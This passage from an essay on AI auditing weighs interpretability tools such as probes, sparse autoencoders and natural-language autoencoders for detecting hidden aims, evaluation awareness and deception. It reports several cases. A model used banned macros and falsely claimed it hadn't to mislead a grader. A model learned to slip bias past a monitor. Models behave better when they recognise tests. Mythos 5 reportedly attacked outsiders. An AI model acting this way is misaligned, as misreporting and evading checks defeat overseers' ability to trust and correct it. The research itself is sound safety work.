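The scoring may also have affected the results. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using a rubric from the earlier experiments. The researchers thought the rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause that rewarded it. They adjusted the grader until it matched their own verdicts on 22 reports, then used it unchanged on the full set.

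The NLA didn't help at all when agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the Oxford documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with the complete data did worse because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages and mostly searched there, but an NLA improved their results. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents explain behaviour they had already found through conversation.

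The 3 per cent baseline also depends on how good the agents are at ordinary investigation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, describes an experiment in which audits caught models that sabotaged work openly, but automated agents missed subtle sabotage unless people also read the transcripts. Skilled people with only black-box access might do much better than 3 per cent.

### When researchers know what to look for

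Detecting requests for help with a crime is easier than finding an unknown hidden aim, because a company can collect examples of such requests and train a probe on them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders would improve on ordinary probes for this task. They trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that the ordinary probes were almost perfect and the autoencoders did worse. The autoencoders may have done worse because they discard part of the activations, which leaves detectors built on their features with less information.

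*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing autoencoders in conditions that make concepts hard to detect, where readable features should have helped most. Autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. They also looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, until the researchers got similar results with simpler tools. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say their findings had become "substantially more negative" since their post a few months earlier. Newer methods, including NLAs, could also look valuable only until somebody puts real effort into a simpler alternative.

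Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a simple, boring technique that works. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda as once seeing a low chance that mechanistic interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" and now seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". Nanda still sees a use for sparse autoencoders when researchers don't know which concept matters. The auditing benchmark tested this use, with disappointing results. Autoencoders trained on generic text found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. This result came from only one altered model, and the autoencoder's training data contained nothing about the Oxford study.

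Probes are already useful. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them as a first check for jailbreaks, before a more compute-intensive one. Probes need orders of magnitude less compute than having a language model classify the text. But a jailbreak is visible in the prompt, so a black-box classifier can find it too. In this case, white-box access makes detection more efficient but doesn't reveal anything hidden.

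Single neurons might be useful when nobody has labelled examples. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open models by looking at what activated them and what they added to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, but this requires access to the original.

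Shone and Dunlap's most relevant result concerns "unlearning", in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers may judge success by how badly the model then does on a test of that knowledge. Most of the methods they tried seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model would look safe on the test, but someone might later recover the knowledge. Fine-tuning might expose the same problem, so researchers still need to find out whether examining neurons takes less work or is more reliable than fine-tuning.

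### How much misconduct did Sonnet 4.5's tests miss?

When Lindsey's team weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's announcement, calls 8 per cent the more realistic figure. It is probably closer to the true rate than zero is, but the true rate could still be much higher or lower.

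Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it still recognises half of the tests under steering. If it misbehaves in 8 per cent of all the tests, it misbehaves in 16 per cent of those it does not recognise. But if the steering vector encourages misconduct, the true rate in unrecognised tests could be below 8 per cent. A useful control is to steer with unrelated vectors of the same length. If those raise the rate of misconduct as much, the steering might just be disrupting the model.

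Even without an exact rate, the experiment gave good reason to distrust the original score. Testers could try to get the same information from behaviour alone by writing more realistic scenarios. They would then need some way to tell whether the model detected that the scenarios were artificial, and its own statements may not reveal this.

### Suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. They took 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activations at each one. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if another model judged that at least one description indicated Opus thought it was being tested.

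In a test of whether Opus would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the NLA found signs that Opus was aware of being tested 16 per cent of the time, though Opus never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports 26 per cent on a well-known set of coding problems, and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed their data to be used for training. The NLA's figure was above 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test. Opus explicitly mentioned being tested more than 5 per cent of the time on only one evaluation, which gave it a chance to blackmail an engineer.

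The method marks a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions suggests a test, which could easily produce false alarms. If each description had a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a test, the method would mark about 22 per cent of transcripts. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that the error rate is much lower there. It could be higher for benchmark problems, because many of them look like exam questions and the NLA might be describing that format rather than a belief about being tested. The researchers designed their grader to tell these apart, and it agreed with their judgements on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

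Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its beliefs. Steering Opus towards evaluation awareness raised the NLA's figure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the figure. They also had Claude rewrite test prompts to sound like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Across eleven evaluations, the figure fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences could be due to chance. These results suggest that the NLA tracks something related to evaluation awareness. The researchers don't claim that its percentages are accurate, and recommend using them only for comparisons.

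In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than Opus stated it, so reading the transcripts would have revealed more. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage in which Opus mentioned its suspicion. Even when the researchers looked at tokens next to that passage, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test.

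Another black-box option is to ask the model afterwards whether the exchange was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA because the question could lead the model to notice clues it had missed at the time, and because a deceptive model could lie. The UK AI Security Institute faced the first problem when it questioned Mythos 5. Both reasons are sensible, but a direct comparison of the two methods on the same transcripts would be more convincing, especially since follow-up questions require far fewer resources.

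### Explaining behaviour that people have already noticed

Internal methods have been more clearly useful for explaining strange behaviour after someone has noticed it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that, well before writing any Russian, Opus had fixated on the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original languages. They searched the data and found such examples. The case is persuasive because the NLA led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without it.

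In another case, Opus used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might look like deliberate concealment. The NLA and an attribution graph both indicated that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only as Opus wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive.

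A more worrying example comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. One task prohibited macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. A reviewer could have found the false statement by reading the code. The NLA added evidence about the motive, because its descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

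In all these cases, the first clue was odd behaviour. Finding the cause of a problem can help developers fix it, but it doesn't show that internal methods would have found the problem if nobody had noticed the behaviour.

### Why it is hard to score a deception detector

Researchers most want to detect a model that behaves perfectly while deceiving its developers. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most, strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

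They compare this with deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Someone could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by looking sceptical and seeing whether it changes its approach. Similar experiments can help with AI systems, but they take careful work for each behaviour.

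In one example, a model was trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries without representing the reason. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit but say that finding out would take further investigation. Until someone investigates, nobody knows whether a good detector should flag the model.

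Many researchers get deceptive examples by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, so the model may just be playing a part. Prompts can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Suppose a test has 100 "deceptive" examples, of which 90 are role-play and 10 are strategic deception, the kind that matters. A detector that recognises only role-play will catch 90 per cent of the examples and miss all 10 cases of strategic deception.

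Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and think each could help, but not enough. Researchers could detect statements that a model believes to be false without working out its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could train a model to deceive, but it would be just as hard to know whether the model was deceiving strategically or by reflex. Labels based on a model's written reasoning were sound for the models of 2025, but they become less useful as models write out less of their reasoning, which is also when developers will most need white-box detectors.

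This does not favour black-box methods, because a tester who asks a model "Did you just lie?" needs the same labelled examples to find out whether the answers are reliable.

### Descriptions that can be false

NLA descriptions can also contain invented details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a poem about a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another description, from a passage about Korean history, named a Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and so were statements that recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so more training of the same kind may not fix the problem.

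The researchers measured this by comparing descriptions with the text the model had read. They can't check a claim about the model's thoughts in the same way. The part of an NLA that writes descriptions is a language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activations don't contain. A probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum. An NLA could also miss something dangerous that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

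The computation they require also limits their use. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Lindsey acknowledges that the monitors Anthropic bases on such tools are still too unreliable to be its main defence.

### What would count as added assurance

A method can find some hidden aims and still provide little assurance when it finds none. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit never accuses an innocent model. If the audit catches a share *c* of the models with hidden aims, then the chance that a model has one after passing is

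remaining risk = 0.1 × (1 − c) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9]

| Share of hidden aims caught | Remaining risk after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 91% | 1.0% |

The top two rows use approximately the win rates from the auditing benchmark. These rates may understate how much the agents could help with a real decision, because an agent that noticed many odd behaviours but misidentified the cause would still have reason for concern. Repeating an audit could also help. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 80 per cent of the time. But attempts that use the same tool are likely to miss the same things.

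A better experiment would use many models, some with planted aims and some without. The people who planted the aims would use varied training methods, leave no documents that revealed the answer, and take no part in the audits. Some aims would affect behaviour only in situations that auditors were unlikely to try. Auditors would be randomly assigned black-box or full access, would all have the same budget, and would have to give a verdict on every model.

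Internal access would add assurance if auditors who had it found many more of the planted aims than auditors with only black-box access, without wrongly flagging more models that had none. This advantage would also have to hold when developers had trained some of the models to evade the tools. If black-box auditors did just as well by spending their whole budget on conversations and better scenarios, internal access would have added nothing to those audits.

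Planted aims may differ from those that arise by accident, so researchers should also use the real incidents of 2026. Anthropic has its models' weights, so it can recompute their activations from the transcripts. It could mix the runs in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders with thousands of ordinary ones, then compare a monitor that reads activations with one that reads only text, allowing both the same number of false alarms. The activation monitor would prove useful if it flagged the attacks before any malicious code went out and the text monitor missed them because the written reasoning made them seem justified. If the text monitor caught as many attacks just as early, the case for reading activations would be much weaker.
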